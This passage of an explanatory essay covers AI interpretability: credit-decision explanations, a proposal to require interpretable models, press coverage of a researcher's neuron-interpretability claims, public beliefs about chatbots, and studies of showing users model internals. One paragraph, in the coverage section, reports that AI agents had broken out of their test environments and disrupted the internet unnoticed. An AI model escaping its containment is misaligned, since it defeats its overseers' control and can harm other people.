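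The model might also infer facts that no transaction states, such as Ana's religion, pregnancy or health, from payments to a mosque, a maternity shop or a clinic. Removing those payments would be a useful test, but her other spending might reveal the same information. A linear probe could show whether the model's activations contain the information, and ablation could show whether it affects the decision. Even if researchers found no effect, they could not rule out another route through the model. Here the lender's ability to give an accurate reason does depend on how well anyone understands the network.

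### Requiring a readable model where one is as good

A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by restricting which models lenders use. In 2026, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril proposed that the law require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) presents the proposal, which draws on Rudin's argument that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones.

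Kayser-Bril thinks that explaining a black box is impossible by definition, because if its explanations are always right, it is no longer a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, people cannot trust them. The claim about trust is too strong, since people reasonably rely on doctors and engineers whose explanations are sometimes wrong. But it is partly right about legal rights, because Ana gains nothing from an explanation that is right for most other applicants and wrong for her. He also criticises specialists who study users' psychology to make black boxes inspire trust. A lender could satisfy many customers with a persuasive but false account of its model.

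The proposal is practical for a decision like Ana's, which involves four facts in a table. A scorecard would show how many points she lost for each fact, without anyone having to rerun anything. Kayser-Bril thinks the main obstacle is that companies could not charge much for such a simple model, a problem Rudin had identified.

The words "perform as well" would cause most of the legal disputes. A lender with records of a million loans may find that its network's error rate is 0.2 percentage points lower than the best scorecard's. That small difference amounts to 2,000 fewer mistakes per million decisions. A legislature would have to decide how many extra mistakes it will accept to get a readable model, and whether to count mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals equally. Two models with the same overall accuracy could also make mistakes about different groups of people.

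Someone also has to search for the readable model. A lender has no reason to look if the regulator has to prove that one exists. Requiring the lender to prove that none exists would set it an almost impossible task, because it can show only that the models it tried did worse. A workable rule would probably specify a reasonable search, such as testing several standard kinds of interpretable model on the same data and publishing the results.

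The proposal is much less useful for a model that reads bank statements, because nobody knows of a short list of rules that can process text equally well. A lender could have a language model sort the transactions into named categories and then apply a scorecard to the totals. Ana could then see the points for each category and dispute any transaction put in the wrong one. The model's reasons for labeling a payment as gambling would remain opaque, but a person could check the label by looking at the payment.

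### Which duties depend on the science

The dispute between the limits and effort hypotheses makes little difference to a lender that uses a few named facts. The lender can already tell applicants what data it used, what would have changed the result and how to challenge it, so it cannot cite the nature of neural networks as a reason for refusing. The dispute also does not affect trade secrecy claims, which courts can examine whether the method is a scorecard or a large network.

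The dispute matters more when a network reads text or images and the law requires the actual reasons for its decision. Better tools may let lenders use such models lawfully if the effort hypothesis is right, but some of these models may never qualify if the limits hypothesis is right. Under either hypothesis, a US lender that can't give accurate reasons for a model's decisions must use another method for which it can.

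Neither the GDPR's right to information nor Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act require proof that a model contains no hidden aim or that it will never use a forbidden trait. A law that did would depend almost entirely on the science, and no current method could supply such proof for a large language model.

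## What the public is told and believes about how AI works

Most people who hear about interpretability hear about it from journalists. Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026, and within five days news sites in China, the United States and Britain had covered it. The essay was long, technical and hedged, so it's a good case for examining how journalists convey a result to the public.

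### From a working hypothesis to a headline

The essay's first lines describe it as informal and a "working hypothesis". Its main figure for language models comes from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits" of one model, Qwen3-32B. A long note beside the figure lists the choices it depends on.

But the title is unqualified, and the summary at the top claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Journalists who presented the claim as settled were following the title and ignoring the line beneath it.

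The Chinese technology press covered the essay quickly. DeepTech深科技's headline, *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), means "Is AI about to crack AI's black box?" On the same day, 雷峰网 began its headline with "Overturning everything!" In the United States, Landymore (2026) wrote in Futurism that the essay had stunned Silicon Valley, under the headline *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. In Britain, IBTimes UK published *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

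| Outlet | Date | Claim in the headline | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTech深科技 | 16 October | The functions of 90% of neurons can be explained | A preliminary estimate for one language model, with each neuron's two poles counted separately |
| 雷峰网 | 16 October | AI is not a black box, and 99% of neurons are clearly visible | The last layer of a retrained image model |
| Landymore | 19 October | AI is not what people think | A hypothesis about what individual neurons do |
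| IBTimes UK | 20 October | The researcher had "helped prove" that AI was a tangled black box | A 2020 paper that described its own claims as speculative |

The British headline exaggerates the old result more than it does the new one. It is also the only one of the four headlines with an objection directly beneath it, in which Neel Nanda complains that the essay uses the word "readable" too broadly.

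Landymore's article is more careful than its subheading and search-engine summary. The subheading says "industry figures" praised the essay as a "major moment in scientific history", but the article attributes those words to one OpenAI researcher. The summary says people can "precisely map" how models think, but Cammarata warns against treating his numbers as precise. Landymore adds that everything depends on Cammarata being right.

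The essay's timing helps explain the excitement. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026), it followed a summer in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments and caused disruption on the internet, often without their makers noticing. Landymore writes that AI leaders hoped to find out why agents go rogue and stop it. A list of what neurons respond to is unlikely to be enough for that, because an agent's decision to break into a system depends on many neurons and attention heads acting together.

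### Where the 99 percent came from

The figure in 雷峰网's headline seems to cover AI in general. The article later limits it to the last layer of the modern vision models that Cammarata's team tested. In the essay, the 99 to 100 percent describes one layer of InceptionV1, after Cammarata improved the architecture and retrained the network.

That layer has 1,024 neurons. Qwen3-32B, which is much closer to what people have in mind when they read about AI, has about 1.6 million. The article's opening line adds to the confusion by defending a "large model" (大模型) for putting cats and cars together. In Chinese, the term usually means a system like those behind chatbots, not a small image classifier like InceptionV1. Sina, a large Chinese news portal, republished the article under the same headline.

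The 90 and 99 percent figures in that day's two Chinese headlines describe different kinds of network and use different standards, though anyone who saw both could have taken them for rival estimates of the same thing. A neuron in the image model had to be "easily interpretable", while a pole in the language model had to have one main function.

The article also overstates the case against sparse autoencoders. It reports that the features they extracted responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, and suggests that the celebrated features of recent years were probably artifacts of the tool. Some may have been, but an artifact would not explain why Claude invented an error message for working code when researchers strengthened the feature for coding mistakes. To its credit, 雷峰网 writes that the essay would overturn a decade of assumptions *if* it holds up.

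Three days after those headlines, *MIT Technology Review* reported Cammarata's caution that some people had taken his claims too far, in the article that Newsroom America summarises. Even that article had a headline about an "explosive claim" that had "upended the AI world".

### The claim that even its makers cannot explain AI

The opposite message is older. SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), a post on an investment firm's blog, collects several examples. An IBM writer says of black box models that "their own creators do not fully understand how they work". A *New York Times* headline reads "We Don’t Really Know How A.I. Works. That’s a Problem". Amodei says without qualification that Anthropic does not understand its own creations.

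Researchers do not fully understand how any large language model works. Leaving out the word "fully" may lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that researchers know nothing about them.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, makes the stronger claim that people cannot decode how a network's numbers cause its behaviour, and that "not even our best tools can". It correctly tells readers that they can open a network's file and find millions of these numbers. Its example is a network that recognises cat breeds. But Olah's team traced how InceptionV1 recognises dogs' heads, and researchers have also used networks' weights to explain other behaviours.

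Landymore makes a different mistake when he describes the conventional view. He writes that the exact mechanics of how neurons function are incomprehensible even to the researchers who create them. Researchers do know how a single neuron works, because a programmer wrote its mechanics down. They have difficulty understanding how so many neurons work together.

The university talk that Henry attended shows how easily the idea that no one fully understands AI merges with the idea that AI is a black box. In a quiz, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked which groups fully understand how models like GPT and Claude work. The options included computer scientists, employees of the big laboratories, and Geoffrey Hinton. The answer, on a slide about black boxes, was that no one does. Henry was due to argue later that day that AI is *not* a black box, but he kept quiet because the question was about full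 understanding and the answer was right.

His own talk was about access to the weights, and he was right about that too. Looking inside an open model no longer takes much expertise. Cammarata has put his retrained image network online for people to browse, and Tigges and colleagues published an online atlas of neurons with their paper. Shone and Dunlap needed only a public Llama model to find the neuron that adds "John" to the output.

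The two popular messages, that understanding AI is hopeless and that it is already done, do little to help a reader decide how far to trust a chatbot. An April 2025 Quanta Magazine headline, "Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand", is closer to the truth because it describes the task only as difficult.

### What people think a chatbot does

Both messages rely on the audience knowing roughly what a language model is. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked more than 2,000 US adults what they thought an AI tool like ChatGPT was doing when they asked it a question, and gave them four answers to choose from.

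| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up an exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Predicting the next words from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Having a person in the background write the reply | 6% |

The second answer, which an engineer would choose, got little more than the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The most popular answer is understandable, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and a user who sees a list of links may reasonably think of a lookup. The poll also could not distinguish people who held a firm view from those who had never considered the matter and picked whatever sounded most like a computer.

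If the poll is roughly right, about two thirds of Americans think AI returns answers that people put into a database or wrote in a script. If that were true, a false answer would mean that an employee had entered a false fact, and the company could correct it by finding the entry. To someone who believes this, it would make little sense to hear that engineers cannot say why a model gave an answer, or that they are starting to find out.

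Even the engineer's answer, that a model predicts the next word, describes what the model produces more than how it produces it. Lindsey's team found, for example, that Claude chose a rhyming word before writing the line.

The Searchlight question does not measure whether people think developers understand their systems. Someone who chose "predicting the next words" might believe that engineers know exactly how the prediction works, or that they have no idea. Polls about trust don't measure this either, because a person can distrust a company that understands its product perfectly well, as many people distrust tobacco companies. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and found that 59 percent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 58 percent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too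 much.

These figures don't show whether opacity is one reason people want regulation. A pollster could find out by telling a random half of the sample that developers cannot fully explain their models, then asking everyone the same question about new laws. The pollster would have to word the statement carefully, because "cannot fully explain" and "do not understand" might well produce different answers.

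There is better evidence on how knowledge of AI relates to willingness to use it. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical. They were also more likely to see it as magical, which seemed to account for much of the difference in openness. If that is right, explaining the technology better might make some people less keen on it. But the finding is mostly a correlation, and people who know more about AI differ from others in many other ways.

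### Showing users what is inside

Some researchers have tried showing people a model's internals directly, rather than through journalists. Pat Pataranutaporn, Anthony Baez and Sheer Karny of the MIT Media Lab built an interface for people who design their own chatbots, usually by writing a few sentences about the personality they want. MIT News' *Neural transparency and the future of AI design* (2026) describes how it works. The researchers choose a trait, such as sycophancy, and find a direction for it by difference in means, comparing prompts that ask for the trait with prompts that ask for its opposite.

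direction = average activation for "flatter" − average activation for "be blunt"

reading = (activation for the user's description · direction) / length of direction

In an invented example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for flattery and (0, 1) for bluntness. The direction is the difference between them, (4, 0), which has a length of 4. If a user's description produces an activation of (3, 2), the reading is (3 × 4 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 3. The average for bluntness has a reading of 0 and the average for flattery has a reading of 4, so this chatbot is three quarters of the way to flattery. The interface shows the readings for all the traits in a ring-shaped chart before the user starts chatting.

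Difference in means detected concepts well in AxBench, but predicting behaviour is harder. A chatbot's sycophancy depends on what its user says, and the chart appears before the user has said anything.

Participants in the study first guessed what traits their chatbots would have. According to MIT News, they tended to expect more of the good traits and less of the harmful ones, including sycophancy, than the chatbots had. The researchers' paper reports that participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. The researchers compared the guesses with the model's trait activations, so a wrong guess shows that someone misjudged the chatbot's behaviour only to the extent that the activations predict it.

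The paper reports that people who saw the chart trusted the system significantly more than people who used an ordinary interface, but did not revise their chatbots any differently. This is rather worrying, because a chart showing that a chatbot flatters users ought to lower its designer's trust, or at least prompt the designer to revise the chatbot. People may trust the system more because they feel they have looked inside it.

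Malin Eiband and colleagues had found hints of this in 2019. In a small experiment with an app that recommended meals, they gave some users "placebic" explanations, which had the form of a reason but no content. These users trusted the app about as much as users who received real explanations. Adding a placebo to the MIT design would also be useful. If a chart drawn from random numbers raised trust by the same amount, the increase would not be due to what the readings showed.

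Researchers can test people's judgement more clearly with much simpler models, because they can show people the whole mechanism. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw how much each fact added to the price, and others saw only the model's estimate.

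People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at deciding when to follow it. When the model badly overpriced an odd apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see inside were worse at noticing the error. The researchers suspect that these people had too much to look at. These models were completely transparent, with at most eight weights to read, so better interpretability could not have fixed the problem.

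Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, when they came with explanations. The tasks included judging product reviews and answering questions from a law school entrance exam.

The chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero improved, but they were among the best players in the world and practised on puzzles. Newsroom America notes that Been Kim, who worked on that study, drew on the educational idea of a "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can manage with some help. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is far from being able to use a chart of its activations. A plain warning that the chatbot is likely to flatter them might help more, and researchers could compare the two with the same participants.
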